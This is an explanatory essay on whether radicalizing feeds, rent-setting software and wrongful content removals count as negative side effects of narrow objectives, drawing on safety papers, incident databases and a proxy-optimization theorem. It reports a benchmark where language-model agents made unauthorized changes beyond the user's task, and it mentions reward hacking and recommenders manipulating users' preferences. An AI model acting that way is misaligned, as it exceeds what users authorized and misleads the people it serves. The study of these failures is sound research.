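# Are radicalizing recommendations, algorithmic rent increases and wrongful content removals negative side effects of narrow objectives?

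## What the 2016 paper meant by a negative side effect

In AI safety research, a negative side effect is harm that a system does, while doing its task, to something its objective leaves out. The term's usual meaning comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016). The paper's standard example is a robot that knocks over a vase because the vase is on the quickest route and the robot's objective includes only the task.

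Harms from ordinary commercial software have since raised the question of how broadly the idea applies. A video feed may lead some viewers toward extremist material. A program that recommends rents to landlords may push rents up. A spam filter takes down lawful posts. In each case the software does roughly what its makers built it to do, but people are harmed anyway. People disagree about whether this is the same failure as the broken vase. Part of the disagreement is about facts, such as whether recommendations radicalize anyone, but a good deal of it is about what the 2016 definition covers, and the text is not entirely clear on that.

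### Objective functions and accidents

An objective function is the quantity that engineers build a system to maximize or minimize. For a video feed it might be expected watch time, for a rent program the landlord's revenue, and for a spam filter the share of messages it sorts wrongly. Training adjusts the model's parameters little by little to improve this quantity, so a consideration that isn't part of it doesn't directly affect what the model learns.

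The number is nearly always a simplified stand-in for what the designer wants. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021), a brief for policymakers, explains this with a robot that carries a mug. The designer wants the robot to move the mug to its new place within a certain time without breaking anything, but may write a formula that rewards keeping a distance from other objects and subtracts points for slowness or for putting the mug in the wrong spot. The robot's behavior is distinct from both the designer's goal and the formula, and sometimes the error in the formula is visible only in that behavior.

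Amodei and colleagues define an accident as "unintended and harmful behavior" that may emerge from the poor design of a real system, and they sort accidents by where the design went wrong. First, the designer may have written down the wrong objective. Second, the designer may know the right objective but find it impractical to check often, as when a person would need hours to inspect each room a robot cleans. Third, the objective may be right but the learning poor, because the system had too little data or tried something dangerous while exploring. They place negative side effects in the first group, along with reward hacking.

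A designer wants a robot to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in the path. Suppose the robot earns 100 points for delivering the box and loses one point for every second it takes. The straight route takes ten seconds, breaks the vase and scores 90. The detour takes twelve seconds and scores 88. The score doesn't include the value of the vase, so the robot would break even a priceless one to save two seconds. Amodei and colleagues argue that an objective that concerns one aspect of a large environment may "implicitly express indifference" over the other aspects, and that a system optimizing it may then badly disrupt them for even a tiny advantage in the task.

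A designer who thinks of the vase beforehand can subtract 50 points for breaking it, so that the detour scores higher. But a room contains many other things that could be damaged, such as electrical sockets and walls, and listing them all may not be feasible. According to the paper, the designer should have formalized something closer to "do the task, within common-sense constraints."

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* argues that side effects are worth studying as a general problem, not just as mistakes for each designer to fix in each objective, because they look alike across very different tasks. Knocking over furniture is bad whether the robot paints, cleans or runs a factory, so a remedy such as a penalty on impact might carry over from one system to another. The paper also argues that side effects should be bad on average, because a random disturbance moves the world away from a state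 that people may have arranged to suit themselves. Both arguments fit furniture well, but it is much less obvious that extremist videos and high rents resemble each other in the same way.

### Neighboring failures

Reward hacking means scoring well on the objective in a way that defeats the designer's purpose. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess can close its eyes and leave the office dirty. In the vase example, by contrast, the robot does deliver the box but damages something outside the task. The distinction matters for commercial software because Amodei and colleagues classified one commercial example, a feedback loop in online advertising, as reward hacking.

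A robustness failure comes from changed conditions or unfamiliar inputs. In the paper's example, a robot learns on factory floors that harsh cleaning materials work, then uses them in an office, where they do damage. The robot's objective may be sound, but it lacks experience of offices.

Later researchers regrouped these problems. Ortega, Everitt and colleagues (2017) built a set of small test environments, each with a performance score hidden from the learning system. They called a problem one of robustness if the hidden score matched the reward the system could see, and one of specification if the two differed. A widely used 2018 version by Ortega and Maini added a third category, assurance. In that version, a specification failure is a system pursuing something other than what its designers intended, a robustness failure is one that appears under changed conditions or inputs, and an assurance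 failure is one where people cannot adequately monitor or control the system. Side effects and reward hacking both count as specification failures. The vocabulary is still in use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, places the problem of chatbots that reinforce users' harmful beliefs under specification and validation.

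Researchers can now measure side effects in office software that are similar to the broken vase. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports tests of 11 language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 (both since superseded), on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. The tests checked separately whether the model reached the user's goal and whether it changed anything the user had not authorized. In one type of task, the user asks for a reply to a customer's email about an outage, and the model also comments on a linked internal ticket. Of the runs that reached the goal, 12.8% included an unauthorized change.

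That figure includes ambiguous requests, where any action before a clarifying question counts as a violation; on the unambiguous tasks the share falls to 4.1%. The benchmark measures breaches of permission, whether or not they harmed anyone. The models were also told to ask when a request was unclear, so the results do not establish that an omission from an objective function caused the extra changes. They do show software that works only on records and messages finishing a task while disturbing something else, as in the vase example.

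### Four conditions, and the vase

Amodei and colleagues never set out a list of requirements that a harm must meet to count as a negative side effect. The four that follow are an interpretation of their text:

- **Omission:** the objective leaves out the thing that comes to harm.
- **Causation:** pursuing the task causes the harm.
- **No intent:** the designer did not intend it.
- **Persistence:** perfect learning would not remove it.

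The omission condition comes from the passage on indifference. The broken vase meets it because no term in the robot's score refers to the vase. The condition applies to the function the engineers used in training, regardless of what they intended. Amodei and colleagues make this fairly clear when they discuss objectives that are hard to evaluate, where the full objective might penalize a side effect that the easier approximation used in training omits. So a designer can know that vases matter and still produce a system that breaks them. The condition excludes a robot that earns points for breakage, because the damage is then part of what the score measures.

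A broken vase counts as a side effect only if the robot causes the break by going about its task. A vase broken by an earthquake during the delivery does not count, nor does one that a colleague knocks over while the robot is passing. To measure impact, Amodei and colleagues suggest comparing what happened with what would have happened if the robot had stood still, and this comparison can also serve as a test of causation. The test is easy to apply in an office. However, they warn that the passive baseline is not always easy to define, since a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box is hardly passive. It is harder still to say what doing nothing would mean for a system that is already part of a housing market or of how people get their news.

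The requirement about intent is ambiguous. Amodei and colleagues call accidents "unintended" in one place and describe a system that "produced harmful and unexpected results" in another, but the two words do not cover the same cases. If the designer wanted the vase whole and forgot about it, the breakage is an accident on either reading. If the designer wanted to be rid of the vase, it is not an accident. But if the designer noticed the vase on the floor plan and decided that a penalty term was not worth an afternoon's work, the breakage is unintended but expected.

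Later writers mostly lean toward the stricter reading, "did not expect." *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) confines accidents to harm that people or systems cause without realizing the consequences. Rudner and Toner note that a system with a well-specified objective can still do harm if its designer is malicious or "simply indifferent to potential harms," so the careless designer's vase would not count as a specification failure. The 2016 account does presuppose some difference between what the designer wrote and what the designer wanted. There is no such difference when a company wrote down exactly what it wanted and accepted the damage. The weaker wording, "did not intend," seems to me the fairer starting point because it leaves the question open for each case, but a reader who prefers "did not expect" will reject more cases.

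Unlike failures of learning, side effects persist with more training. In the 2016 account, a wrong objective leads to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data." More practice makes the robot's estimated scores of 90 for the straight route and 88 for the detour more certain, so it breaks the vase more reliably. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) separates the question "Did I build the system right?", to which the answer is yes for this robot, from "Did I build the right system?", to which the answer is no.

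*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) describes a vase broken for a different reason. A robotic vacuum encounters the vase, which is outside its training data, and breaks it because it has not learned that vases are fragile. The paper treats this as a robustness problem. Better training could prevent this accident, but it would not protect the vase in the path of the box.

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2021) defines negative side effects more broadly than the 2016 paper, as undesired effects that occur in addition to the intended ones, and expressly includes harms from incomplete knowledge. One of its examples is a self-driving car in Boston that stopped for seagulls standing in the street. The car's objective, not to run into obstacles, was what its users wanted, but the car didn't know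 that it could edge forward to startle the birds. Engineers later added that knowledge. The car's behavior is a side effect under the 2021 definition, but it fails the 2016 requirement of persistence because the added knowledge fixed it. The wider definition easily covers feeds, rents and filters, but it no longer picks out a particular cause.

### Three passages that bear on the dispute

Amodei and colleagues did not expect much damage from software that only gives advice. Systems that "simply output a recommendation to human users," they wrote, typically have relatively limited potential to cause harm, and they contrasted these with machines that control industrial processes directly. Their example was speech systems. On its face the remark counts against the whole comparison, since a rent program recommends a price and a feed recommends a video, while a person accepts the one and watches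 the other. (A filter that deletes posts by itself is on the other side of their contrast.)

However, the remark predicts the size of the harm and is not part of the definition. They made it while discussing three trends, including greater autonomy, that they thought would make accidents worse, and they added that safety problems can exist without any of the three. Another trend was complexity. They thought side effects were much more likely in a complex environment, and few environments are more complex than a large public. The accompanying announcement, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (Olah, 2016), called the paper's five problems "minor issues today" that would matter for future systems. So the group was looking ahead, mostly to robots and other agents, and the text offers little sign that they had rents or radicalization in mind.

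In a second passage, however, Amodei and colleagues wrote that avoiding side effects is a proxy for what people really care about, which is avoiding negative externalities. An externality is a cost that falls on people outside a decision rather than on whoever made it. They added that if everyone likes a side effect, there is no need to avoid it. On this view, the vase matters because somebody wanted it whole, and a tenant or a silenced user deserves at least as much attention as the vase's owner. But externalities need not be accidents. A factory owner may know exactly how much smoke drifts over the town, and the smoke is still an externality. A known cost that a company leaves to others therefore fits the economic term more easily than it fits "unexpected."

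Amodei and colleagues supported work on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy, but described accidents as "another class of problem." Higher rents could be classed as economics, and the removal of lawful speech as policy or fairness, so a strict reading could put both outside the paper's scope. However, the paper's section on related work describes many of these topics as closely related to accidents or overlapping with them, and the policy entry covers how to predict and respond to the economic and social consequences of machine learning. The later *Safe Machine Learning* workshop at ICLR, a machine learning conference, went further by listing fairness under specification, alongside side effects and reward hacking.

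## How incident databases have coded these harms

Public incident databases already include records of radicalizing recommendations, rent-setting software and wrongful content removals. In the AI Incident Database, one of the largest, two label sets have fields for technical causes, and another mixes causes with outcomes. This partly contradicts one argument for relabeling the records by cause, which is that existing labels record only outcomes, such as exposure to extremist videos. However, none of the labels that annotators use most refers to harm to something an objective left out.

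### How an entry is made

Anyone can start an entry by submitting a published report, usually a news article, through a web form. Editors review each submission and group reports of the same event into one incident. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the editors' working definition of an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment where an AI system is implicated. Because the harm is only alleged, an entry does not establish that it happened or that the software caused it. A submitter needs only a "plausible argument" that someone came to harm (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025, *From Incidents to Insights*).

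When Richards and colleagues downloaded the database in March 2025, it held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports, with one to 58 reports per incident. A handful of people, most of them current or former editors, had submitted hundreds of reports each. A year later the total was 1,366 incidents and 5,499 reports, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Because the database depends on what journalists cover and what volunteers submit, its counts show how people have labeled the harms they noticed but are a poor measure of how common each harm is.

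The editors accept harms to society as well as to individuals. Paeth and colleagues single out recommendation systems because their effects may be spread over thousands of people and not be visible in any one person. They describe such incidents as among the most pressing to identify but also the hardest to analyze and compare with others.

Outside groups supply most of the AI Incident Database's analysis as sets of labels, which the database calls taxonomies. Its *List of taxonomies* currently has three: CSETv1, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET); GMF, which stands for goals, methods and failures; and a set from the MIT AI Risk Repository. An earlier CSET taxonomy, CSETv0, is no longer listed, but its definitions and counts are still online.

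### Label sets with a field for causes

CSETv0 annotators could classify an incident's failures as specification, robustness or assurance, the three categories of the 2018 scheme by Ortega and Maini. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page, they chose specification for 45 incidents, robustness for 35, assurance for 16 and "unknown/unclear" for 22. That makes 118 labels for 100 incidents, so some incidents have more than one.

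The database has recorded causes as well as outcomes, and the most frequent cause in CSETv0 is the category that includes side effects. But that category also includes reward hacking, so the count doesn't show how many of the 45 incidents were side effects.

CSETv0 also had a field for intent, in which annotators marked 72 incidents as accidents, 24 as unclear and four as "deliberate or expected." The last label applies when at least one responsible party very probably expected the system to behave more or less as it did. It therefore covers both a company that wanted the harm and one that only foresaw how its software would behave. The 2016 text leaves open whether an accident must be unexpected or only unintended, while under CSETv0 it must be unexpected.

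The test also concerns the system's behavior more than the harm. If a feed raises watch time as its engineers planned but hurts some viewers in a way the engineers didn't foresee, CSETv0's definitions don't make clear which label fits. The low count of four also doesn't show that companies rarely expect what their systems do, because annotators needed strong evidence of expectation before they could use the label, and news articles seldom contain any.

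CSETv1 dropped the three-way question about causes. CSET built it mainly to establish whether harm occurred and of what kind. The underlying framework, presented in CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm*, separates tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible harm, which people usually cannot observe directly. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Annotator 1* page, two annotators classify every incident independently, colleagues review the results, and CSET checks a random selection before publication. By 2024, CSETv1 covered 214 incidents.

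Two questions on the form, *CSETv1_Annotator-1*, still bear on the four conditions for a side effect. The first is whether the technology can be "directly and clearly linked" to the bad outcome. Annotators may answer yes only if the harm might not have occurred had the technology acted differently, which is close to the causation condition. The second is whether someone developed or deployed the system to do harm, which covers part of the intent condition. The form has no question about what the system was optimizing or what its objective omitted. It does have a free-text field for tools and methods, with "optimization" among the suggested entries, but the guidance warns that annotators will probably lack the information and should then write "unclear." The complaint that records log outcomes and not causes is therefore nearly right for CSETv1.

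GMF, by contrast, exists to record technical causes. Pittaras and McGregor, in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, start from the fact that outsiders seldom know exactly why a system failed, and propose a way to make an informed guess:

1. The annotator reads the system's goal, such as translation, from the news report.
2. The annotator looks up earlier incidents with the same goal to see what methods those systems used.
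3. From these precedents and general technical knowledge, the annotator infers the likely method, and then the likely cause of failure.

Each label comes with a supporting passage from the report, space for an explanation, and a marker of confidence. "Known" means the factor almost certainly contributed to the failure, and "potential" means it probably did. In the worked example, Facebook's software translated an Arabic "good morning" into Hebrew as "attack them," and Israeli police arrested the man who had posted it. The software's goal is clear from the report, but the annotators inferred two causes, biased data and too little data, using similar translation errors and expert knowledge of languages with many dialects.

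Pittaras and McGregor tried the method on 41 incidents. The annotators gave each incident 3.78 failure causes on average and marked 51.32% of the labels as only potential, meaning they would not call them near certain. So even expert annotators were often listing plausible explanations.

The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page lists the failure causes that annotators have assigned most often. The top five known causes are generalization failure (68 incidents), unsafe exposure or access (47), lack of transparency (42), distributional bias (39) and misinformation generation hazard (36). The top five potential causes are limited dataset (26), distributional bias (25), generalization failure (24), incomplete data attribute capture (20) and underfitting (15). None of these labels refers to a misaligned objective or a side effect. Annotators can add new labels, so a less common label for one of these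 may exist, but they can have applied it at most 36 times as a known cause and 15 times as a potential one.

One reason to expect few such labels is that GMF is designed to classify technical failures. Paeth and colleagues acknowledge that this is a poor fit for a database that also includes harms "without technical failings," such as deepfakes, where the software works and its user is malicious, and harms to society that nobody attributes to a technical failure. They suggest that annotators need not apply GMF to such cases. The broken vase is hard to classify under this kind of scheme because the fault is in the scoring, not the learning. But Pittaras and McGregor include a system's specifications among the places where technical failures can arise, so GMF can cover a faulty objective.

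GMF's "goal" field doesn't specify a system's objective function either. Annotators have marked content recommendation as the known goal in 16 incidents and automated content curation in 15. These labels describe a system's job, and two feeds with the same job could have quite different objective functions.

### Labels applied by machine

People assigned the labels in the CSETv0, CSETv1 and GMF sets. In the MIT set, a language model assigns them after reading all the reports attached to an incident. The AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI incident classification* page introduced this method as a proof of concept to explore what automated analysis can and cannot do. Automated labeling has given the MIT set much wider coverage than the others, with 988 incidents on the database's *MIT* page.

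The model places each incident in one of seven risk domains and one of 23 subdomains. It also records the main cause of the risk (AI, human or other), the timing, and whether the harm was intentional. Here too, "intentional" means the outcome was expected from pursuing a goal, so the label can apply even when nobody wanted the harm. The model marked 560 incidents as unintentional, 416 as intentional and 12 as other.

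The closest label for a misaligned objective is subdomain 7.1, "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values." Under its definition, which mentions reward hacking, humans may introduce such misalignment during design. The label is hardly ever used. Of the 261 incidents in domain 7, 253 are in subdomain 7.3, "lack of capability or robustness," which leaves eight for 7.1 and the three other subdomains combined. The wording of 7.1 would also discourage its use for ordinary software, because a rent program or a spam filter pursues a goal that a company gave it, and few readers of a news story would say that it had goals of its own.

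The labels for the main cause are also less informative than they look. "AI" means that the risk comes from the system's own decisions or actions, while "human" covers choices such as using poor training data. A designer's poor choice of objective therefore seems to belong under "human," although it harms people through the system's decisions. Negative side effects involve both causes, but the model must assign a single label.

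MIT's *Incident view* now also lists possible causes for each incident, which a language model generates. Other projects mostly record outcomes. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* lists metadata, also generated by a language model, that include the type and severity of harm, the people affected and the country.

Researchers outside the databases have coded causes using several schemes that don't match one another. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) classifies 202 privacy and ethical incidents by cause and responsible party, among other things. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) looks for "sociotechnical failure modes," on the ground that choosing a remedy requires knowing the underlying problem. CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* returns to the question that CSETv1 dropped and sorts the ways deployed AI leads to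 harm into six mechanisms. These efforts clearly show a demand for labels that explain how a harm came about.

### Five records compared

In the AI Incident Database, *Incident 89* concerns a New Zealand government report on the radicalization of the Christchurch mosque attacker, and *Incident 263* concerns claims that YouTube's recommendations drew young men toward the far right. *Incident 376* covers RealPage, whose software recommends rents. In *Incident 710*, Facebook's software flagged posts by the Auschwitz Memorial Museum as bullying and nudity, and in *Incident 796* it removed wildfire warnings as spam.

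| Record | Reports | Label sets listed | CSETv0 cause | MIT domain | MIT subdomain | MIT intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89: Christchurch and YouTube | 1 | CSETv0, CSETv1, GMF, MIT | Robustness, assurance | 1. Discrimination and toxicity | 1.2. Exposure to toxic content | Unintentional |
| 263: YouTube and the far right | 1 | GMF, MIT | None | 4. Malicious actors and misuse | 4.1. Disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale | Unintentional |
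| 376: RealPage | 14 | MIT | None | 6. Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 6.2. Increased inequality and decline in employment quality | Intentional |
| 710: Auschwitz museum posts | 1 | MIT | None | 7. AI system safety, failures, and limitations | 7.3. Lack of capability or robustness | Unintentional |
| 796: Wildfire posts | 3 | MIT | None | 7. AI system safety, failures, and limitations | 7.3. Lack of capability or robustness | Unintentional |

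The model labeled the main cause as AI and the timing as after deployment in all five records. Record 89 lists CSETv1 among its human-made label sets, but in the 2024 version of the entry, the CSETv1 section contains only the incident number. Records 89 and 263 both list GMF, another human-made set, but display no GMF labels. The CSETv0 label on record 89 is therefore the only human judgment about cause across the five records.

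The annotators chose the labels robustness and assurance, which does not favor the side-effect reading. If YouTube's recommender did harm because its objective ignored radicalization, one would expect the label "specification." The annotators may have regarded extremist uploads as the unsafe input and thought that YouTube could not monitor what its system recommended, but CSETv0 has no field for their reasons, so this is a guess. The entry rests on a single magazine article, so the label is weak evidence either way.

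Records 89 and 263 both contain similar allegations that YouTube's recommendations helped to radicalize viewers, yet they are in different MIT domains. The placement of record 263 is odd because subdomain 4.1 is for people who use AI systems "with the aim of manipulating political processes, public opinion, and behavior," but the model also classified the incident as unintentional and caused mainly by AI. The entry contains no allegation that a propagandist was steering the recommendations. A researcher who searched by domain for every case of radicalization by recommendation would find one of these records and miss the other.

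RealPage's category also fits only loosely. The definition of subdomain 6.2 covers automated jobs, worse employment and workers' dependence on their employers, but not prices or housing. The subdomain's title includes inequality, which may be why the model assigned it. The "intentional" label is more informative because it distinguishes this record from the other four. If the label is right, higher rents were an expected result of using the software, and so were not accidental on the stricter reading of the condition about intent. But the model assigned the label from reports of allegations, and the label does not distinguish what RealPage expected from what its landlord customers expected.

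Unlike other similar harms, the two Facebook records share an MIT label, and it describes a cause. "Lack of capability or robustness" implies that a better classifier would have left the posts up. If so, both cases fail the condition of persistence. However, this is the most common subdomain, with about a quarter of the 988 incidents, and its definition covers almost any system that performs unreliably. A filter might also remove a lawful post because its objective put too little weight on wrongful removals. The two kinds of mistake would look the same to a reporter and to the person whose post was removed.

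The MIT categories on the five records therefore describe different kinds of things. "Exposure to toxic content" describes what users saw, "increased inequality" a social result, "malicious actors and misuse" somebody's conduct, and "lack of capability or robustness" a defect in the system. All four can apply to a single incident, but the database shows only one subdomain per record. The model has to label either an outcome or a cause, and it has been inconsistent about which. If annotators added "negative side effect" as another subdomain, a record could not show both it and one of these labels, even when both applied. It would work better as a separate field, like the one in CSETv0.

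### Why causes are hard to code from press reports

An annotator needs to know the objective function to decide whether a harm meets the omission condition, and also needs some idea of what the system would have done with better data to decide about persistence. Companies rarely publish either. Richards and colleagues cite several studies that found media reports lack the technical detail developers would need to avoid repeating a mistake. Since 2023 the database's editors have looked for public responses from the companies involved, but only 5.8% of new incidents have one. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* also found that developers and users report too little.

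Better access would still leave some facts unknown. Paeth and colleagues distinguish facts that are unavailable to an editor from facts that nobody can obtain, for instance because a company kept no logs or someone destroyed them. They put causation partly in the second group, because it depends on what would have happened if the system had behaved differently. In record 263, for example, an annotator could not learn from even a detailed newspaper profile whether the viewer would have found the same videos without YouTube's recommendations.

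Richards and colleagues describe one case where public documents made a deep analysis possible. After an autonomous test vehicle killed a pedestrian, the first such death, Macrae identified 24 sources of risk, from technology to company culture, because regulators had investigated the crash and published their findings. Most incidents in the database have nothing comparable. Among the five records, only RealPage's includes a government document, the Justice Department's announcement of its lawsuit against six landlords.

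Gradual harms are also difficult to code. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which applies the MIT labels and also rates severity, warns that its severity scale rates individual incidents and does not capture diffuse harms that accumulate across many events. Gradual radicalization and a general rise in rents are both harms of this kind, so an entry about one viewer or one lawsuit can represent a large harm or a negligible one.

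Studies of agreement between annotators give some idea of how unreliable cause labels are. The usual statistics, Krippendorff's alpha and Cohen's kappa, correct for the agreement expected by chance; 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. In *AI Ethics Issues in Real World* (2022), two people coded incidents by application area and ethical issue, and their alpha averaged 0.94. It was only 0.43 for recruitment, because the coders disagreed about whether software that dismisses employees belonged there.

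Coders agree less on labels closer to causes. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) reports on 1,331 incidents involving children. On a random sample of 150, agreement about failure modes fell below 0.80, the conventional minimum, and the study treats every finding that depends on those labels as provisional. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) tested whether language models and a human coder agreed on which incidents involved people relying too much on AI. They agreed on 78 of 100, a kappa of 0.53.

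These comparisons are suggestive at best, because the studies used different incidents and coding schemes, and in one study a machine did half the coding. Raters can also disagree about labels that have little to do with causes. In *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), raters judged whether incidents matched a named risk. For injuries by autonomous vehicles, the average kappa was only 0.56 between pairs of humans and 0.69 between humans and a language model, though the difference means little because there were only a few raters.

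The same problem limits what anyone can infer from the MIT labels. MIT's *Incident overview* states that its classifier agrees with expert consensus about as well as two independent experts agree with each other. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes how reviewers first coded incidents separately, which set the human baseline, and then settled their differences to produce the labels MIT used to test the models. Matching that baseline is reassuring only if the experts often agree. For CSETv1, Paeth and colleagues report that repeated work on definitions and examples reduced variation between annotators but never removed it, partly because annotators bring their own cultural and personal experience.

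"Negative side effect" would probably be harder to apply consistently than "overreliance." Overreliance is something people do, so a reporter can describe it. A side effect depends on a term missing from the system's objective, and two annotators reading the same article would often have to guess whether it was missing. With GMF's markers, an annotator could record that guess by entering "side effect" as a potential cause and quoting the passage that suggested it, then upgrade the label to "known" if a lawsuit or a company document later revealed the objective.

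## The case for calling them side effects

Some researchers trace a wide range of software harms to one cause: a company has its system maximize something it can measure, and the system does so at the expense of things that matter but that its objective leaves out. If they are right, a feed that maximizes watch time, a program that maximizes rental revenue and a filter that maximizes the spam it catches all fail in the same way as the robot that broke the vase. A shared label would then connect records that incident databases now keep in unrelated categories. However, most of these researchers have made the argument only about recommender systems.

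### Who makes the argument, and about what

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, presented a well-known version of this argument to a US Senate subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023). Companies train recommenders to maximize clicks or other engagement. A recommender can get more clicks by finding content that suits the user, or by changing the user, through "a long-term process of behavior change," into someone whose clicks are easier to predict. People with extreme views are more predictable, so Russell expects the public to become more polarized, even though the algorithms are politically neutral.

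The evidence for this is thin. Russell relies on theory and simulations for the claim that recommenders change users, and on "common sense" for the claim that extreme users are more predictable. Russell told the senators that researchers could not run large-scale tests because the companies were secretive and would not cooperate. The testimony cites a simulation study that Russell co-wrote. According to CITRIS, a University of California research institute, the study revealed that certain recommenders try to manipulate users' preferences, beliefs and moods. But the users were simulated, so the study shows that manipulation can help a recommender meet its objective, not that any company's feed manipulates people.

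*What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) describes a "recommender alignment problem," the problem of matching recommendations to the goals of users, designers and society as a whole. Clickbait is one example. Early recommenders often maximized clicks, which rewarded catchy titles over good content. Companies including Yahoo and Facebook then also began to use the time a reader spends on a page. Time spent is an incomplete objective too, and the paper warns that switching from clicks to time in the app may reduce clickbait but increase addiction, which is harder to measure.

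The same paper observes that the recommenders with "the most troubling side effects" often have passive interfaces, such as endless feeds and autoplay, where users say little about what they want. It also mentions harms to people who don't use the system, as when driving directions send traffic through a quiet neighborhood. Yet Stray and colleagues say there is only weak evidence that recommenders create filter bubbles.

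Carvalho (2022), in *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem*, blames easy metrics such as ad clicks for the "hard-to-measure side-effects" of polarization, addiction and fake news, and cites Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a goal. Smith, Jayne and Burke (2022), in *Recommender Systems and Algorithmic Hate*, give the example of hate speech, which may attract many comments from people who don't want it at the top of their feeds. They add that a platform that serves several groups, such as listeners and podcasters, cannot fully match the goals of any one of them.

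A few authors go beyond recommenders. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) argues that overemphasizing metrics leads to gaming, short-term thinking and other unexpected harms across AI. *POTs* (Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues, 2018) comes closest to an argument that covers several industries. In its examples, social networks that maximize engagement expose users to addiction, navigation apps worsen congestion for all drivers, and Airbnb can change rents in a neighborhood even if it treats its own users fairly.

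Kulynych and colleagues imagine a well-meaning company that wants to maximize both its own gain and the benefit to society, but has only an incomplete estimate of the benefit to society. They define the externality of its system as B(θ*) − B(θ°), where B is the true social benefit, θ* is the settings the company chooses using its estimate, and θ° is the settings it would choose if it knew B. A negative value means harm. For one class of functions, they show that when the error in the estimate is small, the harm grows roughly with the square of the error.

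*Questioning the assumptions behind fairness solutions* (2018) also attributes externalities to "optimization systems" in general. *Rethinking Optimization* (2025) adds that optimization tends to favor high-priority users and that companies often shift the risks of their experiments onto users.

Applying the argument to rent-setting software or content removal is still an inference. Airbnb affects rents by changing who uses the housing, whereas rent-setting software advises landlords on what to charge. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) largely sets moderation aside and deals with what a feed selects after the platform has removed ineligible posts. Smith and colleagues discuss TikTok's suppression of posts by LGBTQIA+ creators but treat it separately from misaligned objectives.

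### When a partial objective does harm

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes mathematically when optimizing an incomplete objective makes people worse off. Suppose, for example, that a feed affects engagement (e) and users' well-being (w), which compete for 10 units of attention, so e + w = 10. The feed's true value is √e + √w, so each extra unit of either adds less than the one before. The system maximizes only e.

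| Engagement (e) | Well-being (w) | True value (√e + √w) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

At the start, engagement is scarce and well-being plentiful, so trading some well-being for engagement raises the true value. The true value peaks at (5, 5) and then falls, returning to its starting level at (8, 2), when the system has covered three-quarters of the distance. The whole net loss comes from the last two units. The first unit of extra engagement adds about 0.14 to the true value, and the last one subtracts 0.84.

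Early success hides the later harm because the metric and the true value rise together at first. A company that checks its metric during this period will find that users are better off when engagement goes up, and will reasonably conclude that engagement is a good proxy. Nothing in the metric then marks the turning point, since e rises by one unit per step both before and after it. The company would have to measure w to notice, and w is usually missing from the objective because it is hard to measure. (The early gain depends on the starting point. From (5, 5), the first step already does harm.)

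The full model has any number of attributes, L, that a person values. The person's utility U rises with each attribute, but a constraint limits how much of them the world can contain at once, so beyond some point more of one means less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum level. The person gives a robot a proxy, an objective that rises with some of the attributes and ignores at least one. The robot then raises the proxy as far as the constraint allows.

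The paper's main theorem concerns when this must end badly. Choose any level of utility u, however low. If two conditions hold, the robot eventually brings the person's utility down to u or below:

- **Compactness:** the set of feasible states with utility of at least u is closed and bounded, for every u. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.
- **A low floor:** at least one attribute that the proxy ignores can fall far enough.

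The proof starts with the state that has the highest proxy score among all feasible states worth at least u to the person. Compactness guarantees that such a state exists. If an ignored attribute has room to fall, the robot can reduce it slightly and use the shared resource this frees to increase an attribute that the proxy counts, which raises the score. No state worth at least u has a higher score than the starting state, so the new state must be worth less than u. A robot that keeps seeking higher scores therefore ends up below u, whatever algorithm it uses. Without compactness the guarantee fails, because for some proxies the robot can raise the score indefinitely while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

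In the two-attribute example, well-being cannot fall below zero, so the true value never drops below 3.16. The true value rises and then falls, as in the theorem, but the loss is not unlimited. To apply the full theorem to a real feed, we would have to argue that whatever the objective neglects can get much worse, which is easier to believe of extremism than of clickbait.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their theorem with a recommender that has four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The designers put the first two in the objective because well-being is extremely hard to measure. Total utility rises, levels off and then falls quickly, and the same eventually happens with any other pair in the objective. The numbers are invented, so the example isn't evidence about any actual feed.

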